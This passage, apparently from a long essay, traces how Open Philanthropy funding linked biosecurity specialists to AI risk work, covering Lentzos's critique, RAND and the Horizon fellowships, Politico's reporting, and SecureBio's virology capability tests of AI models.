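None of this requires anyone to work on AI, because a respirator filters a virus equally well whether or not a chatbot helped to make the virus. Snyder-Beattie wanted to hire experts in manufacturing and logistics, along with researchers to test ways of protecting buildings. The grants were consistent with this plan. In 2025 Open Philanthropy listed $3.43 million for SecureBio's pathogen-detection project, nearly a hundred times the $37,000 for the virology comparison, and another $754,525 went to a South African study of germ-killing ultraviolet light. Many people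 connected to the programme therefore had little reason to move to AI, and counting only the biologists now at AI companies leaves them out.

AI has nevertheless become part of the case for the whole programme. Snyder-Beattie told Wiblin that AI could make it easier for terrorists, or for an AI system acting on its own, to release an engineered pathogen. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity*, a call for projects with a deadline in May 2026, opens by citing rapid progress in AI and biotechnology and warns that AI could lower the barriers to novel biological weapons. The call covers both preventing engineered threats and responding to them, so a mask designer can now cite AI risk when applying for funding while working only on masks.

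The programme also recruits people who are not biologists. Snyder-Beattie said that people do not need a biology doctorate to contribute, and that leading people in the field had come from software engineering and physics. Some of those who move from biosecurity to AI trained in much the same subjects as the AI researchers they join, which makes it harder to call them all newcomers from another discipline.

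### Lentzos's objection

Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, worried about the effect of Open Philanthropy's money well before language models brought biosecurity and AI risk together. In her 2019 article, *Will splashy philanthropy cause the biosecurity field to focus on the wrong risks?*, she argued that biosecurity covers natural disease, laboratory accidents, negligence, reckless research and deliberate attacks by states or terrorists. She considered global catastrophes among the least likely of these events, yet saw Open Philanthropy's money turning much of the field's experienced research capacity towards them. She feared that the change in what specialists studied, and what they advised governments to do, might be irreversible. She also thought that the foundation had become powerful faster than academics could examine its influence.

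Lentzos had already objected to another donor's priorities. After Bill Gates warned of bioterrorism at a security summit in Munich, *Ignore Bill Gates* (Lentzos, 2017) treated the new interest in the subject as a fashion. Earlier bursts of attention had followed a white supremacist's purchase of plague bacteria in 1995 and the anthrax letters of 2001. Lentzos argues that terrorists have neither the skill nor much desire to build biological weapons of mass destruction, and that talk of them distracts from states. Language models may supply some of the missing skill, but they do not give terrorists the desire.

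Effective altruists discussed Lentzos's 2019 article online. One, who disclosed that they advised philanthropists, objected that she treated funding as a fixed pot when she could have asked the foundation to pay for ordinary biosecurity as well. But part of her complaint was about experienced people, and a specialist who spends the year on extinction risks is not available to work on laboratory accidents, however much money there is for both. The adviser's stronger point was that every funder steers research, including governments, which answer to present voters and so have little reason to protect future generations. The adviser also found it odd to describe the same researchers as talented people whom the field needed to keep and as people whom a rich donor could easily sway, though the foundation may have persuaded them with its arguments.

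A later commenter on *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* (2023), the post in which Nadia declared her scholarship, came closest to identifying the real disagreement. The foundation can agree with Lentzos that these events are very unlikely in the near term, but it funds work on them because it gives great weight to the long term and to rare events with enormous harm. More evidence about terrorists' laboratory skills would narrow the dispute but could not end it, because the two sides would still disagree about how much weight to give the long term.

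Some effective altruists partly agreed with Lentzos. One argued that sudden big changes to a field can more easily harm it than improve it, and that leading biosecurity researchers probably knew its priorities better than a few people at a foundation did. They still expected the extra money to do more good than harm. The effective altruist who started the discussion had talked privately with biosecurity researchers, who were pleased to have a major new funder but wary of how quickly the fundable topics had changed. Some established researchers had switched to global catastrophic biological risks, which they considered a legitimate concern but one that should not crowd out everything else. This account is second-hand and anonymous, but it is the most direct evidence that Lentzos was at least partly right.

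Effective altruist funders had not reshaped biosecurity as a whole by the time its specialists moved into AI. A contractor for Open Philanthropy roughly estimated that philanthropists spent about $1 billion a year on biosecurity. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation gave the most, and effective altruist funders gave only about 4%. Governments spent far more than all the philanthropists together. But the contractor also guessed, without much confidence, that effective altruist funders supplied over 80% of the philanthropic money specifically for global catastrophic biological risks.

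AI risk researchers who wanted a colleague to think about worst-case pandemics would naturally have looked in this small specialism, where Open Philanthropy had paid for much of the work. It is fair to say that the funding reshaped the priorities of researchers who switched topics. "Reshaped" may be the wrong word for the specialism as a whole, since the foundation said in 2017 that there was little there to reshape. The scholarship holders had no earlier priorities in the field to give up, because they were asked about the long-run future when they entered it.

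### Secrecy and deference

Nadia, who was part of the programme's own circle, had a different complaint. She argued in a post that young effective altruists in biosecurity had learned to defer to their seniors because they could not find out what the seniors were thinking. She blamed information hazards, a concept the Oxford institute had applied to biotechnology. Senior people disagreed about which facts were too dangerous to share, and they could not always correct a junior colleague without spreading dangerous information further. She wrote that Open Philanthropy made this worse because it effectively controlled all community-building in the field. Its staff were unusually cautious and had too little time for the private conversations in which a newcomer might have learned to question their strategy.

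According to a researcher who commented on Nadia's draft, the result was a "gospel" of approved projects. When people heard that this researcher worked in biosecurity, they kept asking whether that meant protective equipment or ultraviolet light, as if there were nothing else. A commenter who seems to be Nadia admitted she had started working on protective equipment "by deference".

She contrasted this with AI alignment, where effective altruists argued openly online. Comparing the two risks was difficult, because seriously estimating the chance that a pathogen could cause human extinction requires thinking in detail about how it might happen. On this account, young biosecurity researchers were partly trusting other people's ranking of the risks from AI and biology.

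Secrecy also made it harder for the biosecurity researchers to persuade outsiders. Stockpiling powered respirators at $500 each for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion, and the equipment lasts only about five years. An advocate who wants a government to spend that much has to explain which pathogen would justify it. One professor, broadly sympathetic to longtermism, could not understand how the researchers expected to solve a problem they would not discuss. Nadia suggested clearer written guidance, a hotline for doubtful cases and a private forum.

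Several replies accepted the problem but disputed the cause. The head of biosecurity grants at Effective Giving, another funder, wrote that much of the field's silence came from the time that publishing takes and from worries about donors and public relations, not from dangerous knowledge, and that these causes would be easier to fix. Tessa Alexanian, who had written a guide to information hazards with Chris Bakerlee of Open Philanthropy, said they wrote it for newcomers because newcomers felt intimidated and forced to defer. She added that some people thought the guide encouraged too much secrecy, while others feared that it drew attention to the hazards.

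One commenter thought the difficulty was smaller for policy than Nadia supposed, because natural pandemics and laboratory accidents already justify most of the measures that effective altruists want. Others defended the caution, because states have reportedly started weapons programmes after hearing that their rivals valued such weapons. If so, careless talk could be the greatest danger.

One of Nadia's mentors had described a "backlash" against effective altruism in biosecurity, and another commenter asked for evidence of it. Alexanian cited Lentzos's article, a sceptical series of blog posts and 1a3orn's attack on the bioterrorism papers, but said she would call these criticism or suspicion rather than a backlash.

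Nadia's criticism deserves somewhat less weight because she wrote from her own experience and most of her witnesses were anonymous. However, she was criticising the funder that paid for her research, and the people she thanked for helpful feedback included Sandbrink, whose doctorate it also funded, so the deference was evidently not complete. Snyder-Beattie also answered part of the complaint in his 2025 interview by arguing for masks in public and giving his figures. His $10 respirator works out at 50 cents a year, against $100 for the powered kind in Nadia's example, although they are different devices.

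The commenter who wrote most about careers worked on ultraviolet light. This researcher had avoided technologies that could also help an attacker, partly because they were unsure what was safe to share, and suspected that riskier work might have done more good. Secret work is also hard on junior researchers, who cannot show it to their next employer. Work on masks and ultraviolet lamps raises neither problem. A young biologist who wanted to publish freely therefore had a practical reason, apart from the foundation's preference, to choose physical defence and to avoid the detailed study of biological attacks that testing AI models for misuse depends on.

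## Jason Matheny, RAND and the Washington fellowships

In Washington, biosecurity and AI risk came together in policy institutes and congressional offices, where few people need laboratory skills. Jason Matheny has worked at most of the institutions involved. He trained in public health, worked on existential risk at Oxford, ran a research agency for the US intelligence services, founded a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and served in the White House. Since July 2022 he has led RAND, a large nonprofit research organisation that advises the US government. Open Philanthropy has given the Georgetown centre and RAND about $148 million in total.

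### From malaria to human extinction

Matheny planned to become an architect until he found an old World Bank report on health programmes in poor countries. It showed that some programmes could save a life for less than about $1,000, and that the best and worst differed enormously in cost-effectiveness. Ord's early work for effective altruism made much the same comparison. Matheny (2017) told an audience of effective altruists that he gave up architecture and spent several years working on malaria, tuberculosis and HIV, mostly in South Asia.

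Matheny changed direction again in 2002, when scientists built the polio virus from chemicals. According to RAND's *'The Future Could Be Brilliant'* (2022), he was working on HIV prevention in India at the time, and some of his colleagues, who had spent decades eradicating smallpox, now feared that someone would rebuild it. He emailed Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range threats, and Marshall invited him to meet.

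Matheny earned a business degree in 2003 and a master's in public health in 2004. According to an undated Lifeboat Foundation biography, *Jason G. Matheny, MBA, MPH*, he studied biological weapons and pandemics at the Center for Biosecurity while working on a doctorate in health economics at Johns Hopkins. In 2007 he published a paper in *Risk Analysis* on reducing the risk of human extinction. He had searched two large indexes of economics and social science and found almost nothing on whether such work was cost-effective, so he made his own estimate for asteroid defence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie made a similar estimate for biosecurity ten years later.

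Matheny also worked on existential risk at the Future of Humanity Institute, according to the introduction to his 2016 conference talk, *Government-driven science and technology*. U.S. Congress' *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023) lists only "Oxford University", without a date, but he must have worked there between the institute's founding in 2005 and his move into government in 2009.

Matheny's closest published link to the institute is a short essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *How can we reduce the risk of human extinction?* In it, Sandberg, Matheny and Cirkovic (2008) put the chance of extinction from any one natural hazard below one in 100 million a year and thought human-made dangers were larger. Their worries about engineered pathogens were much the same as Chyba and Nouri's, and they wanted safeguards on DNA synthesizers.

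The essay also helps explain Matheny's odd remark, when he took over RAND, that he hoped to be remembered for "reducing the risk of human extinction by .00000001 percent or greater". A reduction of one in ten billion would save, on average, less than one of the eight billion people now alive. But the essay quotes Carl Sagan's estimate that extinction would prevent some 500 trillion future lives, and if those are counted, the same reduction would save an average of 50,000.

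### When AI became his subject

The 2008 essay contains almost nothing about AI. It says that, further in the future, progress in neuroscience and computing might improve cognition and so speed up the invention of weapons, but it does not develop the point. The institute did not make AI a main subject until about 2011, by which time Matheny had left.

In 2009 Matheny joined IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, to work on better ways of detecting biological weapons. He later oversaw a large experiment in which tens of thousands of ordinary people forecast world events, and he directed the agency from 2015 to 2018. By 2017 he was funding research on AI accidents alongside biosecurity. IARPA had helped lead the White House's AI research strategy, published in October 2016. One of the agency's biologists had more than $50 million to spend on methods for spotting dangerous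 DNA orders.

If Matheny was ever new to AI risk, it was in his early years at IARPA, between 2009 and 2016, and even then he was hardly an outsider. He told the 2017 audience that he had gone into government because people such as Bostrom were better at research than he was, and he could do more good by getting money to them. He also spoke of government jobs that "we should be picking as effective altruists", counting himself among them.

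Matheny is harder to place among the five groups. He had worked on infectious disease for years, and on engineered threats for some time, before he went to Oxford, which makes him a recruited specialist. But he was a student for part of those years, and someone who weighed that heavily could call him an existing member. Either way, his first AI work came after his time at a longtermist institution.

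Matheny had already encountered AI risk before he founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown in January 2019. In March 2021 he left for the White House, where he led policy on technology and national security. RAND's trustees then chose him from more than 200 candidates to lead the organization.

In 2023 Matheny also joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of five people with no financial stake in the company who can select and remove some of its directors. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon 2023), a Politico investigation, dates Matheny's membership to that September, and VentureBeat reported that it lasted until the end of the year.

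### The money for Georgetown and RAND

Open Philanthropy paid $55 million over five years to launch the Georgetown centre, by far its largest AI grant up to then. The foundation's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* cites Matheny himself as much of the reason for the grant. The foundation thought him unusually attentive to risks from new technology, believed that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and had checked that defence and intelligence officials respected him. It warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Five months after he left, it gave the centre another $38.92 million.

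The centre counts as a longtermist institution because its main funder launched it to influence how AI turns out in the long run. But of the seven founding colleagues the foundation described, only Helen Toner had worked for a longtermist organisation. The others included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science, a retired military appeals judge and several specialists in cyber security or data. None of the seven was a biologist, so at the start the centre's main link with biosecurity was Matheny.

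RAND is a much older organisation and was founded for other purposes, so most of its staff who receive Open Philanthropy money count as funded partners. Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND began nine months after Matheny arrived.

| Recipient | Date | Amount | Use | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Georgetown centre | January 2019 | $55 million | Launch | Open Philanthropy |
| Georgetown centre | January 2021 | $8 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
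| Georgetown centre | August 2021 | $38.92 million | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2023 | $5.5 million | Technology policy training and a research fund | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2023 | $14 million | Biosecurity | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | October 2023 | $10.5 million | Emerging technology | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and the research fund | Good Ventures |
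| RAND | Undated | $5 million | Several initiatives | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center | Open Philanthropy |
| RAND | May 2025 | $2.5 million | Training, RAND's graduate school, China studies and research | Good Ventures |

Two of these amounts differ from the figures newspapers usually repeat. Bordelon put the Georgetown centre's 2021 funding at $42 million, but the foundation's two grants add up to almost $47 million. He reported $10 million for RAND's biosecurity work, but the foundation lists $14 million. It may have enlarged that gift after he wrote.

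Every gift to RAND in the table was for Matheny, its president, to spend at his discretion. A funder normally pays for a described project and can refuse the next one if it dislikes the results. This arrangement gave the foundation less control over any single study, but the foundation was relying on Matheny's judgement, which it had known for years was close to its own.

The arrangement also brought AI and biosecurity together, because one person at RAND allocated the money for both. At Open Philanthropy, the two programmes had separate heads. Luke Muehlhauser recommended the $5.5 million for AI, and Snyder-Beattie recommended the biosecurity gift.

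RAND's Meselson Center works on biological threats and new technologies. Its director, Sella Nevo, told VentureBeat in December 2023 that it was RAND's youngest research centre and one of its smallest. It studied the screening of DNA orders, risky research, the use of AI in biology and ways to detect unknown pathogens. Gifts to RAND from Open Philanthropy and other donors paid for the centre and for the report on protecting AI models from theft, which Nevo wrote with four others. Nevo connected such theft with biology because he thought it plausible that within two years someone could misuse the models to develop biological weapons.

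### The Horizon fellowship

In his 2017 talk, Matheny had urged effective altruists to go into government, calculating that a junior official with a 10% chance of influencing a $10 billion decision moves $1 billion in expectation. He said that government was nowhere near having too many effective altruists, advised his listeners to study the careers of people they wanted to imitate, and asked them to get in touch.

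The Horizon Institute for Public Service began systematically placing fellows in government offices in 2022. A 1970 federal law allows a nonprofit to pay the salary of someone who works in a government office, so a senator can have a technology adviser for a year at no cost to the office. Horizon finds, trains and pays the fellows, and the host office decides what they do. Horizon says it does not steer fellows towards particular offices.

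The Horizon fellowship covered both AI and biosecurity from the start. Horizon's founders first ran it as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Bordelon reports "nearly $3 million" for the first group of fellows, which is almost certainly the funding for a technology policy fellowship that the foundation charged to both its AI and biosecurity programmes that January. By October 2023, each of the three senators whom the majority leader had chosen to help him write AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other fellows were at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments, on two congressional committees that dealt with AI, and at RAND and the Georgetown centre.

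The fellowship scheme covered both AI and biosecurity, but fellows did not always work on both. Senator Todd Young's fellow was a biosecurity specialist, and Young's office said the fellow had little to do with AI policy and spent more time on a national commission on biotechnology. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025), a later fellow, a data scientist at the Commerce Department's export control bureau, studied whether export controls could reduce risks that arise from AI and biology together. He could have entered both fields at once, if he had not worked on either before.

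By then Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats. It had also placed fellows in the White House and at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative policy institute. Many fellows stay on after their year because their hosts or other government offices offer them permanent jobs.

Horizon's people came from the same small set of institutions. Its co-founder and its senior director for programmes had both worked at the Georgetown centre, and Matheny was for a time on Horizon's advisory board.

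### Politico's charge

Bordelon presented these facts as evidence of a coordinated network. He wrote that Open Philanthropy had funded fellows in Congress, the institutes that advised Congress and the researchers who testified there, and that all of them pushed lawmakers to focus on distant dangers of AI rather than present ones such as biased software. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told him that the network's members were "so homogenous in their ideology" and therefore better coordinated than their opponents. Other critics pointed to financial interests. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Muehlhauser, who recommended RAND's AI gifts, sat on Anthropic's board. A licensing law for powerful models, which several people in the network favoured, might protect such companies from smaller rivals.

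The most damaging item concerned Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House. In April 2023, the month of the first gift, Alstott emailed a detailed licensing proposal to a group of policy organisations. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, told the recipients it was not a RAND report, and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, said Alstott wanted it private because it was unfinished. It may have been unfinished, but Alstott had already shared it with congressional staff, as he would a finished proposal.

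In Bordelon's second article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley* (2023), a biosecurity researcher in Washington called the arrival of effective altruists "an epic infiltration" and asked for anonymity for fear of the funders. Other researchers also asked for anonymity because the funders supported their employers. Readers cannot check what anonymous witnesses say or what grudges they have, but the researchers' fear is itself some evidence that they depend on the funders.

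The researcher's choice of word also reflects how an established biosecurity specialist in Washington saw the effective altruists, as newcomers to both biosecurity and AI. To people already working on AI risk, the biologists look like the newcomers.

Nancy Connell of Rutgers University said on the record that when she worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, her superiors had pressed researchers to describe problems as catastrophic in order to win Open Philanthropy grants. Her firsthand account is close to what Lentzos had feared in 2019. The centre replied that its work on large biological threats predated its first grant from the foundation in 2016, and that the foundation had never paid it to study existential risks. Both accounts can be true, because the centre could have expanded its existing work to suit a donor. Connell also offered the weaker evidence that she thought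 one could recognise effective altruists by their habit of going by three initials.

### The answers

Nobody disputed that the money and the placements were real. The replies were about what they meant.

Hiday said RAND's rules prevent any funder from influencing its conclusions and that the gifts had no bearing on its recommendations. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship pursued no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said the foundation had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that it funded many people who did not share its concerns. Alexander Berger, the foundation's chief executive, responded to the complaint about speculative dangers by saying that people had also called work on pandemics speculative until Covid-19.

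Bordelon found a document from August 2022 in which Open Philanthropy said the Horizon fellowship would consider people who shared its interests in global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy also said it welcomed "ideological diversity" and did not require a particular worldview. Zwetsloot's statement about screening may be accurate, since people can be interested in catastrophic risks without holding a particular belief about how likely they are. But considering that interest would still tilt the applicants towards people who already found the subject important.

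Zwetsloot said that Horizon now operated separately from Open Philanthropy, but did not answer when Bordelon asked how much of its money still came from there. The Washington Examiner later reported that Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023 alone, about four times the original sum. An organisation that relies on one donor can still make its own decisions, but it would struggle to survive if the donor disapproved and withdrew funding.

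The argument that the fellows hold a range of views is stronger. Some Horizon fellows have published essays against apocalyptic claims about AI and against heavy regulation, and someone close to the institute told the Examiner that several were sceptical of effective altruism. Fellows who took instructions from a funder would not write such essays. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also pay for technology fellows in Congress, so the practice is not unusual.

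Nevo told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been among the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience would probably have met them. This is a good reason not to treat every acquaintance as a conspiracy, though Nevo was also conceding that the people knew each other. VentureBeat also interviewed Mark Beall, who had run AI policy at the Defense Department and objected to the whole story. He said that officials had worked on AI dangers long before effective altruists "stumbled into Washington policymaking circles", and that it was wrong to think anyone had duped them. Beall had helped set up the Pentagon's AI centre, so he had his own record to defend, but his career also shows that the government had AI specialists of its own.

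Bordelon reported that RAND had played a crucial part in drafting President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Nevo said that his centre had not been directly involved and had not known about the order, though its work might have influenced parts of it indirectly. But Matheny told an internal meeting that October that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action expected the following week. As Nevo pointed out, advising governments is RAND's ordinary business. The critics objected mainly to who paid for the advice.

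### RAND's 2024 experiment

In January 2024 RAND published a red-team study, in which people play the part of attackers. Teams planned a large biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model, and experts judged how workable the plans were. Sandbrink had asked for this kind of comparison the year before. The plans made with a language model were not significantly better than the others, a result that suited RAND's critics. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a reference page on the subject, rated the study the most rigorous experiment up to that time.

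A few weeks earlier, Raji had complained to Bordelon about a study by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy, saying that everything the chatbot had told its users was already on Google. Two anonymous biosecurity researchers had told Bordelon that they saw little or no evidence of added danger. RAND, which had received at least $30 million from Open Philanthropy since the previous April, had now produced evidence that supported their view.

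This is strong evidence against the crude charge that a funder buys the conclusion it wants. It is weaker evidence against Lentzos's version, because a funder can decide which questions researchers study without influencing their answers. RAND also had a reason to show its independence that winter, when members of Congress were questioning its ties and its possible role in government research on AI safety. Alstott had warned a Senate panel about AI and biological weapons in September, four months before the result came out.

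People inside RAND also disagreed openly. Marek Posard, a military sociologist at RAND, called the philosophical quarrels over AI, including those over effective altruism, a distraction from policy. He told VentureBeat that people could try to push an ideology at RAND, but that the organization was not set up for it.

The experiment tested planning, not laboratory work, and a study of this kind can miss a modest effect if it has few teams. It also used 2023 models, and later tests superseded its results. By April 2025, OpenAI no longer claimed that its models posed no immediate biological risk.

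## Kevin Esvelt and SecureBio

Several of the later tests came from SecureBio, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that the biologist Kevin Esvelt founded in 2022. Esvelt is harder to classify than Matheny. He had made his name in gene editing before any longtermist funder supported him, but Open Philanthropy had funded his research for four years by the time he first worked on AI.

### From gene drives to pandemics

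Esvelt is best known for his work on gene drives. An organism normally passes a given gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive raises that share towards 100%, so a change made in a few animals can spread through a wild population. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *CRISPR cryptography* (2022), Esvelt was at Harvard's Wyss Institute in 2013 when he had the idea of building gene drives with CRISPR, a new and fairly easy gene-editing tool. When he and his colleagues published the idea in 2014, they also called for public debate and regulation before anyone used it in the wild. He now leads the Sculpting Evolution group at the MIT Media Lab.

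Esvelt's concerns later extended to engineered pandemics. Open Philanthropy began to support him in March 2019, giving his group $1 million over two years for research on global catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare. Claire Zabel, who had compared a similar list of causes in her 2017 talk to effective altruists, investigated the grant. The overlap suggests that Esvelt shared some of effective altruists' interests before he received the grant, although researchers also learn to describe their work in terms that suit a funder. Two years later, Snyder-Beattie investigated a second $1 million grant, whose purpose Open Philanthropy described simply as biosecurity.

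In 2021 Esvelt's group started the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a pathogen-detection project. It later moved to SecureBio in stages, according to SecureBio's announcement of the project's new name. SoGive's *Call notes with SecureBio*, a donor adviser's record of a conversation in January 2024, describes two of SecureBio's early staff, neither of whom was a biologist. Ben Mueller joined from a financial technology company in early 2022, when SecureBio was little more than a plan to delay, detect and defend against engineered pandemics. Tiffany Tzeng had studied moral philosophy and managed products at the retailer Wayfair, and her involvement in effective altruism had led her to look for longtermist work.

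Open Philanthropy continued to fund Esvelt's MIT group after SecureBio began.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | MIT group | $1,000,000 | Catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2021 | MIT group | $1,000,000 | Biosecurity | Good Ventures |
| November 2021 | MIT | $85,000 | A course taught by Esvelt and the journalist Michael Specter, and a seminar for journalists | Open Philanthropy |
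| After November 2021 | MIT group, through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $100,000 | Support for the group | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2022 | SecureBio | $1,420,937 | Reducing risks from biotechnology | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2022 | MIT group | $2,648,881 | Mainly early detection | Open Philanthropy |
| After December 2022 | MIT group | $264,000 | Research and related activities | Open Philanthropy |
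| August 2023 | SecureBio | $570,000 | Early warning of new pathogens | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2024 | SecureBio | $4,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| February 2025 | SecureBio | $3,430,000 | Nucleic Acid Observatory | Good Ventures |
| March 2025 | SecureBio | $37,000 | Testing a group of experts on virology questions | Open Philanthropy |
| Undated | SecureBio | $18,550 | A website tracking AI models' scores in biology | Open Philanthropy |

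The grants total about $14.6 million, of which the foundation set aside only $55,550 for work on AI. SecureBio could also spend its general support on AI, so the share that went to AI is larger. But most of the money with a stated purpose went to the kind of biosecurity work Snyder-Beattie favours.

### First work on AI

Esvelt's first known AI project was the 2023 classroom exercise at MIT with chatbots and untrained students, which Sandbrink criticised for having no comparison group. SecureBio's *AI and Biotechnology Risks* lists the resulting paper, by Emily Soice and colleagues, among the organisation's AI publications.

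That October, Anjali Gopal, Esvelt and seven colleagues published a paper on whether releasing future language models for anyone to download would give many people access to pandemic agents. In February 2024, Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) wrote to NIST, the US standards agency, that SecureBio had expanded its technical team because AI had progressed rapidly over the past year. They cited Sandbrink, Nelson and Moulange on the risks. They said current models "do not seem to significantly increase biological risk", citing RAND's experiment and a similar one by OpenAI, but warned that the models were improving quickly.

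Mueller says the programme began because AI companies wanted help understanding what their models could do in biology. His account appears in *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, alongside a farewell from Donoughe, the programme's first director. If he is right, companies drew SecureBio into AI, more because they lacked biologists than because of how longtermists ranked causes.

SecureBio still depended on its existing funds to start its AI work. It told SoGive that this work cost $700,000 every six months and that core funds would cover it only until March or April 2024. Open Philanthropy's 2022 grant provided about $474,000 a year, roughly a third of the cost of the AI work alone. SecureBio also relied on AI safety organisations. METR, which tests models for dangerous abilities, joined its early discussions with companies, and the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, led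 the computing infrastructure work for a project to make models safer.

Donors in the same network encouraged the move. In its charity recommendation *SecureBio*, Founders Pledge praised Esvelt's standing and his care with information hazards, and urged donors to help SecureBio expand its team working on the misuse of language models.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's best-known test, the Virology Capabilities Test, came out in 2025. It has 279 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Jasper Götting, a virologist, co-led the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies, helped fund it. The Center for AI Safety also contributed, as Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) notes.

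The test's designers gave practising virologists questions from their own specialties and compared their answers with those of AI models. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 got 43.8% right and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions they attempted. Publicly available models had overtaken the experts many months before SecureBio could confirm it, which is an argument for testing models before release.

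By early 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had cited SecureBio's tests in their safety documents, according to *SecureBio AI* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026). In 2025 SecureBio tripled its AI staff and began licensing tests to several companies, which it also supplied with lists of dangerous topics to remove from training data. It had a research contract with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and a share in a contract to test models for the European Union's AI Office. Mueller and Donoughe also report a multi-year grant from Coefficient Giving in 2025 but do not give its size.

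OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released to selected organisations in June 2026, has since outscored every human expert on all four of SecureBio's tests of knowledge. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives its score on the virology test as about 54%. In November, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported that Beam, another developer's model, had scored 61% on a different SecureBio test, on which the human comparison score was 31%.

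These scores measure answers to questions, and Mueller and Donoughe concede that nobody yet knows how much real-world danger they indicate. SecureBio's scientists also found that GPT-5.6 Sol still needed human judgement in technical work.

The results also affect what biologists can offer AI risk research. SecureBio's experts originally wrote the questions and checked the answers, but Donoughe points out that they can no longer supply a reliable answer key once models do better than they do. He also thinks scientists overestimate both their own abilities and the difficulty of writing down what they know. The laboratory knowledge that made biologists valuable to AI companies in 2023 may therefore become less of an advantage, although someone still has to design experiments to check a model's predictions.

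### Money from the companies it tests

SecureBio now has other large funders. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit linked to the company, gave it $17.2 million to cut the time needed to detect a new pathogen from fourteen days to three. That gift is larger than all the Open Philanthropy grants in the table combined. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* explains that the money can pay only for detection, and that the AI team has separate leaders and budgets.

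AI companies also pay for some of the tests on their own models. Under SecureBio's published principles, no payment may depend on the results, and a company may ask for confidential business information to be removed from a report but may not hide a bad finding. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is some evidence that it follows these rules, because the report disclosed that the model had refused only 66% of high-risk requests, while the best systems refused more than 90%. An organisation can still become gentler with a client over several years without breaking any written rule.

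### Who did the testing

Esvelt left SecureBio's board in September 2024 to focus on his work at MIT, according to Longterm Wiki's *SecureBio*. Most of the organisation's AI testing has therefore happened under other people, some of whom had much shorter histories with longtermist institutions.

Seth Donoughe has a Harvard doctorate in evolutionary biology and was a research biologist for 16 years. He was a postdoctoral researcher in Chicago when Mueller met him in February 2024 and recruited him to lead the AI programme. He has no earlier longtermist post on the public record, so he is a clear example of a recruited specialist.

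Götting took the more familiar route from biosecurity into AI. His profile at MATS, the AI safety training programme, lists a virology doctorate from Hannover Medical School and a fellowship on cleaning air with ultraviolet light, a subject that Open Philanthropy also supports. He joined SecureBio in spring 2024. He does not fit neatly into any of the five groups, because his fellowship was at Convergent Research, which was not clearly a longtermist institution.

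Sanyu Rajakumar, a part-time tester, is closer to someone who entered AI safety and biosecurity together. His MATS page, *Sanyu Rajakumar*, lists a degree in computational biology, research in both fields, and a university AI safety group he co-founded.

Gopal is the clearest example of a staff member who moved to an AI company. *Ms Anjali Gopal*, a biography from the Geneva security centre GCSP, lists a doctorate in bioengineering from Berkeley, research on detecting new pathogens in wastewater, and biosecurity fellowships at Johns Hopkins and the Council on Strategic Risks. According to Longterm Wiki, she helped lead SecureBio's AI project and then joined Anthropic's technical staff. Her move seems to have been unusual, since Mueller praised the rest of the team for resisting the higher pay at AI and biotechnology companies.

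Donoughe left in 2026 for RAND, and Götting succeeded him as director of AI. Donoughe wrote that leaving was his own decision and that he would happily have stayed if he had not wanted to help governments and other organisations prepare for disruption from AI, including emergencies. He thought SecureBio had neither the position nor the resources to coordinate that work. Mueller gave the same reason and said that promoting Götting showed the team could manage without an outside hire. Donoughe remains a senior adviser, which fits their account, though colleagues parting on good terms would be unlikely to publish a disagreement.

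### When a newcomer stops being new

Esvelt is arguably a newcomer, and he counts as a recruited specialist under the rule that an established career comes first. He had invented a powerful biological technology and publicly discussed its dangers about five years before his first Open Philanthropy grant. A computer scientist could not have taken his place. When a commenter on SoGive's notes called him "the bio guy", SoGive agreed.

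But by 2023 Esvelt was also an insider. A longtermist funder had supported his research for four years, and he had founded an organisation that depended heavily on the same funder. One of his first managers had joined because she wanted to do longtermist work. When he and his colleagues wrote to NIST about AI, they relied partly on researchers who had come through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and its offshoots. He meets the definition of an existing member because he worked on biosecurity at a longtermist institution before he worked on AI.

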